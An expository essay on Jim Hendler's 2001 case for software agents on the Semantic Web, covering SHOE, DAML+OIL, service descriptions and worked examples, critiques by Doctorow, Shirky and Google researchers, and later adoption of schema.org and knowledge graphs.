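# Jim Hendler's vision of software agents acting for users on the Semantic Web

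## Who Jim Hendler is and what the Semantic Web was meant to be

Jim Hendler is a computer scientist who helped to create the Semantic Web, a plan for web content to carry machine-readable statements of its meaning alongside the text people read. Hendler (2001), in *Agents and the Semantic Web*, argued that such a web would let software agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person or organisation, find and use online services with less human help. His argument is of interest again because researchers and companies now build agents from large language models (AI models trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language), and these agents work on ordinary web pages. *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents* describes one project in which language models propose, attempt and evaluate tasks across 150,000 live sites. This raises the question of whether the web needed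 the machine-readable statements Hendler proposed. The older question of how much an agent may decide for the person it serves also remains open.

Hendler earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Brown University and became a professor at the University of Maryland, where he headed two laboratories, one of them for autonomous mobile robots. When the 2001 article appeared, he was on leave at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. He was chief scientist of its Information Systems Office and managed its work on agent-based computing. He was therefore directing public money towards the Semantic Web while making the case for it. *The Semantic Web* (Fensel and Musen, 2001), the introduction to the journal issue that carried his article, credits him with starting and running DARPA's initiative. He later moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic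 Institute in Troy, New York, where he gives his title as Tetherless World Professor of Computer, Web and Cognitive Sciences.

### Pages that programs could not use

Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila (2001) used Hendler's home page to explain the problem in *The Semantic Web*, an article for *Scientific American*. (Tim Berners-Lee invented the web in 1989; Ora Lassila was a researcher at Nokia.) A human visitor could follow a link to a short biography and read that Hendler has a doctorate from Brown. A program in 2001 would have had to guess that the biography might contain this fact, and then make sense of the English. Search engines also had no way to determine whether someone who typed "cook" wanted a chef, a recipe or a person of that name.

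The proposed remedy was to record the facts a second time, in a form that programs could use. This begins with an ontology, by which Hendler means a machine-readable set of a subject's terms, the links between them and some simple rules of inference. An ontology of computer science departments, for example, can state that professors work at universities and generally hold doctorates. Semantic markup then links parts of a page or data source to the terms in an ontology. Hendler's page has annotations, which an ordinary browser does not display, recording that he received his doctorate from Brown, so a program can look this up without reading English.

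The web standard for such statements is the Resource Description Framework (RDF). Each statement has a subject, a property and a value, as in "Hendler", "received his doctorate from", "Brown University". Because ordinary words are ambiguous, RDF identifies things and properties by URIs, a class of identifiers that includes web addresses. Berners-Lee and colleagues imagine a business that hires clowns to deliver balloons to its customers. The clowns' firm copies the "addresses" from the business's database without realizing that they are billing addresses, many of them post office boxes, so the clowns end up at post offices. Giving mailing addresses and street addresses different URIs would keep a program from confusing them.

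Rules let a program reach conclusions that nobody wrote down. If an ontology contains the rule that an address is in the same state as its city, a program can work out that Cornell University, being in Ithaca, is in New York State, and can format its address to US standards. An ontology can also specify that one database's "zip code" is another's "postal code". Berners-Lee and colleagues expected the computer to manipulate these terms in ways that people would find useful, but they did not think it would truly understand them.

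Berners-Lee had presented the scheme at a conference in 2000 as a "layer cake" of languages, each using the ones beneath it. Unicode, the standard for written characters, is at the bottom together with URIs. XML is the next layer up. It lets authors divide a document into parts with labels they choose, but a program cannot learn from XML what the labels mean. RDF is above XML, with a companion vocabulary, RDF Schema, for classes and subclasses. Ontologies are above RDF, followed by logic, proof and trust, with digital signatures running alongside.

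An example in the *Scientific American* article illustrates the upper layers. An online service reports that a Ms Cook, whom you met at a trade conference, is now in Johannesburg. This surprises you, so your computer requests a proof from the service and checks that its chain of facts and rules leads to the right Ms Cook. A digital signature lets the computer confirm which source supplied a piece of information. Some programs could already exchange simple proofs in 2001, but Hendler's own article focused on the ontology layer and what agents could do with it.

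### SHOE, the forerunner at Maryland

Hendler's group had been testing the idea since 1995 with SHOE (Simple HTML Ontology Extensions), a set of extra tags for HTML, the language of ordinary web pages. *SHOE* (Heflin, Hendler and Luke, 2000) gives a sample ontology for universities. It defines categories such as Worker, Student and Advisor, relations such as "advises" and "works for", and a rule that anyone who works for an organisation also works for the larger organisation it belongs to. A student called John can then annotate his home page to say that he is a graduate student, that he is 32, and that Mary advises him. SHOE's designers called these statements "claims" because a statement on the web may be false, as *A Portrait of the Semantic Web in Action* (Heflin and Hendler, 2001) points out.

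The group first tried SHOE on computer science departments, using an ontology of 43 categories and 25 relations. Members annotated their own pages, converted an existing dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, and extracted more claims from the staff and course lists on departmental sites. Exposé, a program that follows links between pages, gathered 38,159 claims into a database, which could list one department's faculty in under a quarter of a second. The larger aim was to answer questions that required information from several pages, such as which papers about ontologies had authors at public universities in Maryland. Heflin and Hendler reported that one person using a tool for converting regular lists could mark up the faculty, courses and projects of 15 major departments in a day.

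The second trial was harder. A partnership between the university and the US Food and Drug Administration wanted a website on the risks of "mad cow disease", and the team drew up an ontology of 73 categories and 88 relations. Most of the pages were free text with no lists to convert. None of the annotators was both an AI researcher and an expert on the disease, and they struggled to decide how much detail to record. When Heflin and colleagues demonstrated the system at a conference, most users preferred a simple tool that traced animal material through to finished products over the more powerful general search. Markup evidently took more work when a page was prose than when it already resembled a database. Heflin and Hendler knew that critics regarded the labour of producing markup as the main reason the approach would fail, and they hoped automatic and semi-automatic tools would help.

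### DARPA's programme and DAML+OIL

The approach became a government programme, the DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML), which *The DARPA Agent Markup Language Homepage* dates to August 2000. The programme had 23 research teams (DAML, 2003). DARPA planned to run it until 2003, then extended it through 2005.

Hendler had explained its purpose a few months earlier at a seminar in Germany, which Fensel, Hendler and colleagues summarise in *Dagstuhl-Seminar*. He argued that agents could help people cope with the volume of online data, but that they handled raw data and natural language badly. People should therefore annotate their data sources, with tools to help them. Besides web pages, the language was to describe what a program does, what a sensor produces or how a business process runs, so that agents could link all of these together. Small communities would extend simple ontologies for their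 own use. DARPA paid for both free tools and marked-up content, because Hendler expected neither to appear without the other.

The military purposes were intelligence and command-and-control. Hendler's examples were to better organise large stores of documents, such as those of the Center for Army Lessons Learned, and to combine reports from many sources into warnings of terrorist attacks like the one on the USS Cole in Yemen in 2000.

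European researchers were meanwhile developing OIL, an ontology language based on description logic, a family of logics that let a program work out where a concept belongs in a classification. In October 2000 Hendler and Hans-Georg Stork, of the European Union's research programme on information technology, created a joint committee. DAML's *Joint US/EU ad hoc Agent Markup Language Committee* gives its history. Hendler told the project's mailing list, in *Joint EU/US ad hoc Agent Markup Language Committee*, that the committee had no official standing with DARPA, the EU or the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards.

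By December the committee had merged the two efforts into DAML+OIL. Hendler presented it as a repair of DARPA's first release, with clearer semantics and a better fit with description-logic tools. *Reference description of the DAML+OIL (March 2001) ontology markup language* (van Harmelen, Patel-Schneider and Horrocks, 2001) describes a second version, built on RDF and RDF Schema, with richer ways to define terms than either offered. DAML also added a way to state that two web addresses refer to the same person. SHOE had lacked this, which became a problem in its trials when two sites used different addresses for the same professor. According to *Background* (Dean, 2003), the committee's language went to the W3C in December 2001 as the starting point for a standard. A working group that Hendler co-chaired produced the resulting Web Ontology Language, OWL, according to the University of Maryland's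 *SHOE* page.

### Pete, Lucy and their mother's physiotherapy

The best-known picture of what all this was for is the story that opens the *Scientific American* article. Lucy is at the doctor's office with her mother, who needs to see a specialist and then have a series of physical therapy sessions. She rings her brother Pete, who agrees to share the driving, and she gives the job of arranging the appointments to her agent through a handheld browser. The article's text and its diagram together give these steps:

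1. The agent follows links from Lucy's request to the ontologies that define its key terms, such as "treatment" or "in-plan".
2. It gets the details of the prescribed treatment from the doctor's computer, and the free times of Lucy and Pete from theirs.
3. It goes to a provider-finding service and agrees on a payment for the search.
4. The finding service sends out agents of its own to read the insurance company's lists and the clinics' sites. Lucy wants a provider that her mother's insurance covers, within 20 miles of her mother's home, and with a rating of "excellent" or "very good" from a trusted rating service.
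5. Lucy's agent asks the selected clinics for open appointments, compares these with the two diaries, and makes a tentative reservation.
6. It sends the plan to Lucy and Pete for approval.

Pete rejects the plan because the hospital is across town and he would be driving back in rush hour. He has his own agent repeat the search with stricter limits on place and time. Lucy's agent, which fully trusts Pete's for this task, passes on access certificates and the data it has already sorted. The second plan offers a closer clinic and earlier times, with two warnings. The first is that Pete must move a few less important appointments, which he accepts. The second is that the insurer does not list the clinic under physical therapists, but the agent reports that it has securely verified the clinic's status by other means. The siblings agree to the plan, and later that night Pete has his agent explain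 how it found a clinic that was missing from the list.

Almost every step depends on data that the doctor, the insurer, the rating services or the clinics have published in usable form. Berners-Lee and colleagues expected the clinic's office manager, with no training in computer science, to add the markup using off-the-shelf software and material from the Physical Therapy Association's site. An agent visiting the page could then find which days Dr Hartman works there and what format to use for appointment requests. They thought this possible without science-fiction AI, although they allowed that agents assembling complicated chains of services on demand would need some AI techniques. According to the article's note on its authors, SHOE had demonstrated many of the capabilities in the story. However, the two SHOE trials involved only finding and combining information, not booking, payment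 or bargaining between agents.

### *Spinning the Semantic Web*

The seminar where Hendler presented DAML, held at Dagstuhl in March 2000, also led to a book, *Spinning the Semantic Web* (MIT Press, 2003). Hendler organised the seminar and edited the book with Dieter Fensel, Henry Lieberman and Wolfgang Wahlster. The organisers wanted to bring together specialists in databases, knowledge representation, information retrieval and web standards who would not normally attend the same conferences. One working group had trouble connecting a laptop to the projector, and went on to discuss how a semantic web might let the two devices negotiate the connection automatically.

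*Spinning the Semantic Web* has 41 contributors and 15 chapters, including the editors' introduction, according to a review by Chowdhury (2004). The other 14 chapters are divided into three parts, on languages and ontologies, knowledge support, and what the book calls the dynamic aspect. The book was slow to appear for such a fast-moving field. Ford (2004), reviewing it in *Information Research*, noticed that Berners-Lee had written all but two pages of the foreword in 1997.

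Hendler co-wrote three chapters of *Outcome of a Dagstuhl Seminar*, according to dblp. The first, the introduction, describes the problems of knowledge management and electronic commerce on the web and the components of the proposed solution. The second, with Jeff Heflin and Sean Luke, presents SHOE as a blueprint for the Semantic Web. The third, with Deborah McGuinness, Richard Fikes and Lynn Andrea Stein, covers the history, motivation and syntax of DAML-ONT, the ontology language that preceded DAML+OIL.

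Other contributors wrote the chapters on agents and services, most of which are in the last part. Lassila and Mark Adler describe "semantic gadgets", devices that discover and use the services of other automated systems without human intervention. Christopher Fry, Mike Plusch and Lieberman argue that the meaning of web content is partly dynamic, and show how agent software can deal with it. In the middle part, Rob Jasper and Michael Uschold argue for organising information around the task a user is trying to complete. At the seminar, Jasper had illustrated this with his system for an airline help desk, which built a different interface for each user and task.

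The closing chapter, *Task Achieving Agents on the World Wide Web*, is closest to Hendler's own concern. Tate, Levine and colleagues (2003) wrote that the web had so far dealt mainly with storing and retrieving information, and that its data models reflected this. They wanted more work on modelling activity, including the joint work of people and software agents. Researchers in automated planning had begun to build shared ontologies of tasks, constraints and agent capabilities, and Tate and colleagues offered their own model as a possible foundation for web standards for describing agents and their behaviour.

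## Hendler's 2001 case for agents that can read the web

Hendler opened *Agents and the Semantic Web* by recalling a recent colloquium speaker who had described agents "running around the Web performing complex actions for their users". The speaker called this a "science fiction" vision and argued that it was far off because the infrastructure did not exist. Hendler agreed about the infrastructure but thought "far" was too pessimistic. A crucial missing part, a standard ontology language for the web, was already emerging as DAML+OIL. He concluded that a Semantic Web of agents was a practical goal, although research problems remained. His argument moves from ordinary pages to online services, and then to agents that use those services and deal with each other.

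### Many small ontologies, and markup for free

Hendler expected ontologies to develop as anarchically as the rest of the web. He thought web users would create a great number of small ontologies, consisting largely of pointers to one another, rather than all share a few large, consistent ones drawn up by AI experts. He predicted that within a few years almost every company, university and government agency would want to link its web resources to ontologies, because powerful tools would use the links.

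DARPA's funding was meant to solve the chicken-and-egg problem of tools and marked-up content, but Hendler thought progress would still be slow without some "killer apps". He also argued that making markup easy would not be enough. For many users it had to take no extra effort, as a by-product of normal computer use, and most of them would never know that ontologies existed.

One of Hendler's examples is slide-show software with a library of pictures. Its makers could link each picture to an ontology. If a user then saved a presentation containing a cow and a donkey as a web page, the page would carry links to "barnyard animals", "mammals" and "animals". Another example is a home-page builder that turns an ontology into menus. A user who wants to mention a daughter chooses "person", then "relative", then "daughter", and gets a form for her name, age, photograph and home page. As the tool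 lays out the page, it also records the facts in machine-readable form.

Hendler admitted that the cow might be a school's mascot and the donkey the symbol of a political party. He claimed only that such markup would give search engines clues. Clues are enough for ranking search results, but an agent about to spend someone's money needs statements it can rely on. Hendler's example for such statements is a person who does know what an ontology is.

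Hendler gives the example of Mary, the webmaster of a new online pet shop. Mary browses a public collection of ontologies and picks one for products, choosing the classes and relations she needs and tightening some of them to suit her business. She then links to a biological classification with classes such as "feline" and "canine". She adds a property it lacks, "product shipping type", to "animal" and sets the default value to "alive". She also adds "popular pets" and "exotic pets" as subclasses, because the classification lacks the categories her customers would look for. She saves the result on her own site and can offer it to the public collection for other pet shops to use.

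Mary has commercial reasons to do this. Ontology-based tools help her organise the site, search tools can distinguish it from her competitors' sites, and she can connect it more easily to automated trading between businesses. Her job is also easier than annotating the "mad cow disease" pages was, since she knows her own stock and borrows most of her terms. But she still has to select, trim and extend other people's ontologies, and most of the benefits depend on tools that others have yet to build.

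### Finding a service, using it and knowing what it costs

While writing the article, Hendler wanted to send an online greeting card but did not know the name of a company that offered them. Searching for "web greeting card" returned many pages that displayed cards or just contained the words, and several of the most common search engines left the most popular provider out of their top 20 results. A search for "eCards" would have found it, but he did not know the word. By the time he finished the article, the search engines handled this search better, but they still could not find an anniversary card for his mother-in-law that played "Hava Nagila".

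His solution was to give each service three machine-readable parts: an advertisement, a description and a logic.

The service advertisement states what the service offers. Industry groups were already working on standard vocabularies that would let Mary's shop register as offering to "sell" a "pet". Hendler wanted to write advertisements in an ontology language, so that a search could also use the relations between terms. If the ontology lists roses as a kind of flower, someone looking for roses can find a florist whose advertisement mentions only flowers. The florist may still have no roses, so the agent must check. A program could even find categories that nobody had listed. A search for animals with the size "small" and the type "friendly" might lead to Mary's shop, which has plenty of hamsters and gerbils.

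An agent that has found a shop must still learn how to buy from it. In 2001, an online bookseller took customers through a series of forms and sent them back to the same form if something was missing or wrong. The site's program code set this sequence, and a visiting agent could not easily analyse that code. McIlraith, Son and Zeng (2001) describe the usual workaround in *Semantic Web Services*, an article in the same journal issue. Programmers wrote code by hand to extract information from a page's layout, and had to change the code whenever the layout changed.

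Hendler proposed that the shop publish a service description, which could be as simple as a finite-state machine, a set of states that a transaction can reach and links for the permitted moves between them. DAML+OIL could define the classes State and Link, the subclasses StartState and EndState, a head and a tail for every link, and a name and a list of outgoing links for every state. An agent could read the whole machine before starting, work out what information it needs to reach an EndState, and tell the user if any is missing. Someone could also publish a "standard Web sale" as a fixed set of states and links, and shops could point to it. If the description were also linked to the shop's code, the agent could run the service without the user's intervention.

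The service logic gives the consequences of using the service. Hendler's example is a rule about payment:

`TransferOccurs(#cost, Service) := Reached(ServState11), ServiceCost(#cost)`

The part before the `:=` holds if both conditions after it hold. This rule means that the user pays #cost once the transaction has reached state 11, if #cost is the price of the service. The states and links alone would not show this. Hendler pointed out that people often left a website partway through a transaction and could not always tell whether they had been charged.

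In May 2001 DAML (2001) published a service ontology, DAML-S, with a similar division. Its "profile" describes what a service does, its "model" describes how the service works, and its "grounding" gives technical details of access, such as the communications protocol. The profile also includes the conditions for using a service and the effects of using it. A bookseller, for example, needs a credit card number and the details of the book. The card must be valid and not overdrawn, and the sale moves the book from the warehouse to the buyer's house. Sellers could choose what to advertise. A bookseller who advertised buying but not browsing would discourage agents from visiting only to browse.

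Both schemes put the meaning in data that the service provider publishes, so *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) classifies this generation of web agents as "semantics-in-data".

### A worked example: ordering a hamster

Hendler did not work through a complete order, so this example is invented to show how the parts fit together. Suppose Mary's shop publishes the following order process. The agent must supply the information for each state before it can follow a link to the next.

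| State | Information required | Links lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Basket (StartState) | product code | Delivery or Collection |
| Delivery | name, street address, phone number | Payment |
| Collection | name | Payment |
| Payment | card number, expiry date | Accepted |
| Accepted | preferred day | Finished |
| Finished (EndState) | none | none |

The shop also publishes the price of a hamster, $20, and a rule about payment:

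`TransferOccurs(#cost, PetOrder) := Reached(Accepted), ServiceCost(#cost)`

The user asks for a hamster, and the agent finds the product code in the shop's catalogue. It already has the user's name, street address, card number and expiry date on file. There are two routes from Basket to Finished. For each route, the agent lists all the information required along the way and crosses off what it has:

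- With delivery, the phone number and the preferred day are missing.
- With collection, only the preferred day is missing.

The agent then applies the payment rule. The shop charges the $20 when the order reaches Accepted, which happens as soon as the agent submits the card details. The customer has not chosen a day by then, so someone who gave up on the last page would already have paid. An agent that infers this can ask the customer for the missing information, and for approval of the $20, before it submits the card details.

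The method depends on matching terms. If the user's file has "mobile" where the shop has "phone number", the agent needs a way to find out that the mobile number is acceptable, or it will ask for a number it already has. DAML (2001) used a similar order process to explain its service ontology, with a fictitious bookshop called Congo whose programs include LocateBook, PutInCart, SpecifyDeliveryDetails and FinalizeBuy.

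### Proving a debt of $30

Rules like these would also let agents check each other's claims. In Hendler's illustration, one agent tells another, "You owe me $30", and the other demands proof. The first agent sends three statements, each with a pointer to the place on the web that supports it:

1. `Purchased(user1, book1, AOL)`. User 1 bought book 1 from the internet company AOL. The pointer leads to a transaction record on a confirmation site.
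2. `Priceof(book1, $30)`. The price of book 1 is $30. The pointer leads to an entry in AOL's history database.
3. `Purchase(a, b, c) & Priceof(b, d) -> Owes(a, c, d)`. If a buys b from c, and the price of b is d, then a owes c the amount d. The pointer leads to a product ontology that contains this rule.

The second agent substitutes user 1, book 1, AOL and $30 for a, b, c and d, and derives `Owes(user1, AOL, $30)`. It then follows the pointers, unless an earlier agreement allows it to trust them, and confirms that it can read the ontology and accepts its rules. Finally, it replies that the check is in the email.

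The proof shows that the debt follows from the facts and the rule, so it is only as reliable as they are. The evidence for the price comes from the seller's own database. The rule also needs a condition that the buyer has not yet paid, because without one it would produce the same debt after user 1 had settled the bill. The published figure mistakenly has "Purchased" in the fact and "Purchase" in the rule, a difference that a human reader passes over. A program would treat them as unrelated terms and reject the proof.

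### When agents use different ontologies

The two agents in the illustration rely on the same product ontology. Hendler explained that agents that link to an ontology commit to using its terms as it defines them. If the ontology restricts the values of a property, each agent can assume that the other follows the restriction. In a web of many small ontologies, however, two agents will often have different ones, so Hendler relied on mappings from one ontology to another. A mapping may simply include the other ontology's terms, or it may be a special program that translates terms from one ontology into terms of the other.

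Hendler expected most mappings between ontologies to be partial. Mary, for example, changed some of the definitions she borrowed for her shop's site and kept others. An agent that uses the original animal ontology can still exchange the unchanged terms with her site, and perhaps some that she changed only in restricted ways. Agents whose ontologies differ more may need several mappings in a row, and may end up with very few terms in common, or none.

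Hendler could guarantee that any two agents would share some terms only in a restricted case. Every mapping must be an inclusion, meaning that the lower ontology contains all the terms of the one above it. The ontologies must also form a rooted directed acyclic graph, in which the links never form a cycle and every ontology can be reached from a single one at the top. Every ontology then contains the terms of the top one, so any two agents share at least those.

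They may share nothing else. If the top ontology has only general terms such as "animal" and "product", a pet shop's agent and a vet's agent can establish that both deal with animals, but they have no common term for a vaccination certificate. The guarantee also doesn't cover the part of her ontology that Mary changed, because a term can keep its name while its meaning changes. McIlraith and colleagues warn, for example, that the "due date" on a seller's site might be different from the "due date" on the buyer's.

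A hand-written translation program could deal with such differences, and Hendler thought that these ad hoc mappings might be more powerful or efficient. But their properties could no longer be proved, so nobody could be sure in advance that two agents would have any terms in common after translation. He was deliberately vague about how mappings would work, and offered several possibilities for research. Agents that communicate often might merge their ontologies, while agents exchanging a single message might translate only the terms in that message. A very large ontology such as CYC, a long-running attempt to encode everyday knowledge, might help programs infer the mappings.

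### The fishing boat

Hendler's most dramatic example is a new ending for *The Perfect Storm*, Sebastian Junger's book about a fishing crew who die in a storm at sea. In Hendler's version a wave sweeps the captain's phone overboard, but he still has a wireless web device. The ordinary weather forecast warns of a storm without giving enough detail. He therefore asks an "agent-enabled" geographical site for a satellite photo of this part of the Atlantic, and draws a box on a map. A little later he receives five options:

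- a satellite image from 10 o'clock the previous morning, available on the web
- a new image, to be taken at 10 o'clock that day, for $100 by credit card
- a Coast Guard observer plane, for emergencies only, with the captain liable for the cost of the flight if it does not lead to an emergency pickup
- a high-altitude observer in 13 hours, which requires US military authorisation, a unit code and the commanding officer's name, with a fine or prison for abuse
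- a commercial satellite-image service that expects to open in 2004

The captain chooses the Coast Guard. Its crew see the weather developing and arrange a pickup at sea, and the fishermen survive.

The captain asked for a photograph but was saved by an aircraft, which a keyword search for satellite photos would have been unlikely to suggest. The list also shows what each part of a service class contributes. The agent finds the options through advertisements and learns from descriptions that one requires a credit card and another a military unit code. It gets the warning about who pays for a false alarm from the service logic, and it leaves the choice to the captain.

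The rescue depends on an ontology that relates "satellite photo" to "observer plane" closely enough for a program to offer one in place of the other. Hendler did not explain who would record that connection, or how an agent would determine whether a substitute was close enough to offer.

### Requests, plans and trust

The captain's request also includes an English sentence. Hendler argued for markup because agents have difficulty with natural language, but he did not explain how the site would turn the sentence into ontology terms. Menus like those in his page-building tool would let users pick the terms themselves, but they would suit a request for a photo of a region better than a request for help with an unfamiliar emergency.

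Rescuing the captain took only one service, but Lucy's agent had to combine several to arrange her mother's physiotherapy. Hendler listed planning such combinations as a possible use of service logic that researchers had discussed but not yet implemented. McIlraith and colleagues were already working on it. They treated each service as an action with preconditions and effects, wrote a general procedure for arranging a trip, and had an agent adapt it to each traveller's constraints. In their example, Bob was going from San Francisco to Monterey and preferred to drive if the journey took less than three hours. Yahoo's map service gave a driving time of two hours, so the agent looked for a hire car instead of a flight. It then looked for a hotel, filled in an expense claim and emailed Bob his itinerary. The agent had to extract its information from ordinary web pages, and it made no real bookings,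 for practical and financial reasons.

Three years later, Hendler and colleagues at Maryland adapted the physiotherapy story in *HTN Planning for Web Service Composition Using SHOP2* (Sirin, Parsia and colleagues, 2004). In this version, a brother and sister must collect their mother's prescription, take her to two diagnostic tests and then to a follow-up appointment, with as little driving as possible. The services are described in OWL-S, which W3C identifies as the later name of DAML-S. A planning program called SHOP2 breaks the job into smaller tasks until each is a single call to a service. While planning, it calls the services that only provide information, such as a hospital's free appointments, but simulates those that change something, such as a booking. It consults each source of information only once, because if it checked the hospital's diary again, a slot it had filled in its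 simulation would still appear to be free.

The planner found the best possible solution to every version of the problem that the team tried, and the system could fill in form fields such as the home address from the user's stored data, much as Hendler had proposed. But the planner could only choose among ways of breaking down the job that the researchers had supplied in advance. They also wrote the markup for the online services, because the services had none, and built stand-ins for services they could not use, such as booking a doctor's appointment.

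Hendler left the layers above ontologies, including trust, to other articles. The digital signatures that Berners-Lee and colleagues proposed could expose a bill forged by "the computer-savvy teenager next door", but a signed statement may still be wrong. In Hendler's design, the shop writes both the code that charges the card and the published rule about when it does so, and nothing keeps the two consistent. If Mary changed her site to charge customers one page earlier and forgot to update the rule, an agent following the rule could spend the user's money too soon.

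## Must web content be written for machines?

An agent in Hendler's design acts on what publishers state about their own pages and services, so it depends on their care and honesty. In *Metacrap*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2001) thought publishers would be neither careful nor honest. He wrote the first draft in May 2001, the month of the *Scientific American* article, but did not mention the Semantic Web. He was criticizing metadata, or data that describes other data, such as a title, price or list of keywords. If all suppliers of washing machines described their stock in a common vocabulary, a buyer could search all of it at once. Doctorow called a world of such reliable descriptions "a pipe-dream".

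### Careless, dishonest and competing publishers

Doctorow listed seven obstacles to reliable metadata, several of which concern the people who write it. Sellers compete for attention and gain by lying. Most people will not fill in a description even when it takes one click. Doctorow expected at least one in ten random music files on the file-sharing service Napster to have no title or artist, although the software for making such files had a button that fetched them. People with good reasons to be careful still make mistakes. A search for "plam" on the auction site eBay found nine listings for "Plam Pilots", which buyers would miss if they spelled the Palm Pilot organiser's name correctly.

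His other objections concern the vocabulary. A maker of energy-saving washing machines would put energy consumption at the top of the hierarchy, while a maker of flashy ones would put colour there, so any scheme the industry adopted would favour some manufacturers' products.

Hendler's answer to laziness was to have software produce markup as a by-product of ordinary work. Doctorow wrote that no amount of ease of use would be enough, but Hendler's slide-show program did not require even the click that Doctorow's music files did. Lying is a harder problem for Hendler. Mary, who has commercial reasons to mark up her pet shop's page, might for the same reasons advertise popular pets that she does not stock, and a digital signature would not expose the lie.

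Doctorow did think metadata was useful for rough assumptions, and he trusted it most when people had not written it to get their pages found. His example was Google, which estimated a page's reputation by counting links to it from other authors.

### Deduction in an untidy world

In *The Semantic Web, Syllogism, and Worldview*, Clay Shirky (2003) objected to the reasoning that markup was supposed to support. A program might read that the creator of shirky.com lives in Brooklyn, and that people who live in Brooklyn speak with a Brooklyn accent. It would then conclude that Shirky has the accent, which he does not. The statement about accents is a reasonable generalisation, but it has the same form as a rule without exceptions. Checking every statement against its context would require more statements, each with its own context.

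Shirky also thought that the Semantic Web's supporters solved the easy part of a problem, recording that "Person Name" in one database means "Name" in another, and skipped the hard part, deciding whether John Smith in the first is John Q. Smith in the second. He did not expect people to agree on categories, because categories express a view of the world. The first class in the Soviet library system was "Works of the classical authors of Marxism-Leninism", and the American librarian Melvil Dewey put all non-Christian religions into a single class at the end of the books on religion. Shirky concluded that any global ontology would fail.

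In *Statement of Interest*, a short paper for a workshop of AI researchers, Hendler said that the web was guaranteed to contain inconsistent information. He warned that an ontology might change or move after others had linked to it. He also argued for simple languages: "On the web expressivity is the kiss of death". HTML had spread across the world, while SGML, the more powerful language behind it, had not. He expected many kinds of tools to use ontologies, not only reasoning systems.

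Shirky's point about exceptions applies to Hendler's proof of a $30 debt, which fails if the buyer has already paid. It applies less to a rule about when a shop charges a card, because the shop decides that and can make the rule exact. Drew McDermott (2003), a Yale computer scientist whose earlier critique of deduction Shirky had praised, thought many Semantic Web researchers were too optimistic about deduction, but also that Shirky underestimated the need for it in tasks such as converting one type of data into another. On a W3C mailing list, Newman (2003) quotes Dan Brickley of the W3C as calling rules "the icing on the cake" and saying that the goal was data on the web.

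In *A Little Semantics Goes a Long Way*, Hendler traces the title, his own slogan, to T-shirts he had made for the SHOE project in 1997 or 1998. The slogan meant that SHOE was deliberately less expressive than most languages for representing knowledge. By 2007 he had come to think that the "little" could be very little if there was a lot of data.

*Set the Controls for the Heart of the Web* (Davis, 2006) quotes an editorial in which Hendler explains how little semantics might be enough. If two people agree to use one web address for a particular elephant, they will not confuse it with whatever others call an "elephant". But Hendler also wrote a blog post called "A little is not none", because he did not think publishers could do without semantics altogether.

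### Learning from what people already write

By 2009 the sceptics had an alternative. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, all of Google, argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) that computers could learn a great deal from text that nobody had annotated. Speech recognition and machine translation had succeeded because people transcribe and translate every day, which leaves enormous numbers of examples to learn from. Annotation is slow and expensive, and experts disagree about how to do it. Google had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text, and the size of the collection outweighed the errors in it.

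Halevy and colleagues distinguished interpreting human language from getting online services to work together, which was the Semantic Web's concern. They thought engineers understood the technology for connecting services, but that costs and conflicting interests stood in the way. Project Halo had spent $10,000 a page encoding a chemistry textbook. Most small sites lacked the necessary skills. The leading companies in a field might oppose any ontology that helped their competitors, and there was no established way to deal with people who lied.

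They also pointed out that markup leaves much of the interpretation undone. A column may have a standard identifier for "company name" and still contain "Joe's Pizza", the name of hundreds of businesses. "HP" in the same column could be Hewlett-Packard or, in a list of stock symbols, the drilling company Helmerich & Payne.

To solve this, they proposed looking for patterns in the web's tables. Researchers had extracted 2.5 million distinct sets of column headings from 150 million tables. If two headings rarely appear in the same table but always appear alongside the same other headings, they may well be synonyms. A program could learn this way that "Company" and "Company Name" mean the same thing. Hendler had left such mappings between vocabularies to future research, and this method could produce some of them without requiring anything from publishers.

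### "Where are all the intelligent agents?"

In 2006, IBM, Microsoft and SAP closed the public UDDI registry, where companies could list their web services. The research language OWL-S went to the W3C in 2004 but never became one of its standards. Petrova and colleagues conclude that web agents stayed largely in research prototypes and closed systems because annotation was expensive and large groups found it hard to agree on ontologies.

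In *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*, Hendler (2007) acknowledged that there had been much research and talk about agents but few real-world implementations. The editorial appeared in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, which he then edited. In the next issue, McBurney and Luck (2007) replied in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!* that agent technologies were pervasive.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an agent. In *I'm Squinting… But No Agents So Far*, the developer Seth Ladd (2007) did not count a program that repeats a Google search and reports new results. He wanted one that would book a dental appointment every six months and move it if something important came up. He thought calendars were an ideal place to start because events are easy to encode. But even another adult would need to ask questions about such an instruction, and Ladd did not think people could yet give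 computers such loosely defined tasks. Better markup on the dentist's site would not have helped, because the user's request was vague.

### The markup that did spread

Publishers adopted markup in large numbers once search engines rewarded them for it. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for things such as products, reviews and events, dates from 2011. Search engines can show pictures and ratings from a shop that uses it, which attracts more clicks. In *The Semantic Web: Two Decades On*, Aidan Hogan cites this as evidence that publishers will agree on simple definitions if the incentives are good enough. Many sites embed the data as JSON-LD, which expresses RDF-style statements in a format familiar to web developers. In *Unrethinking the Semantic Web*, Hogan, Lassila and Hendler (2026) report that most of the websites covered by the survey company W3Techs used JSON-LD as of August 2026.

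Hendler expected almost every organisation to want links to ontologies within a few years. His timing was wrong, as schema.org took ten years to appear and adoption in 2026, though a majority, still falls short of "almost every". He was right that publishers would act when powerful tools used the links, and that software would do much of the work. Hogan notes that exporters built into common publishing systems such as Drupal let thousands of sites publish RDF quickly.

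Hendler's forecast of many small, interlinked ontologies fits biomedicine, which has hundreds that work together, but not the shops and news sites that use schema.org's single broad vocabulary.

The critics were also only partly right. Shirky predicted that metadata would spread piecemeal and out of self-interest, and it did. Doctorow thought that competitors would not easily agree on a common vocabulary, but they adopted schema.org, which requires little more than basic labels, such as one identifying a price. The number of sites with markup and its use by search engines don't show how accurate the markup is.

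Knowledge graphs, which store facts as entities and the relations between them, were another success. Wikidata, which volunteers edit, describes more than 100 million entities, and Hogan and colleagues list Amazon and the property site Zillow among the companies with their own graphs. A knowledge graph can give every Joe's Pizza its own identifier, but a program must still match the name on a page to the right one.

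### Meaning in the data or in the model

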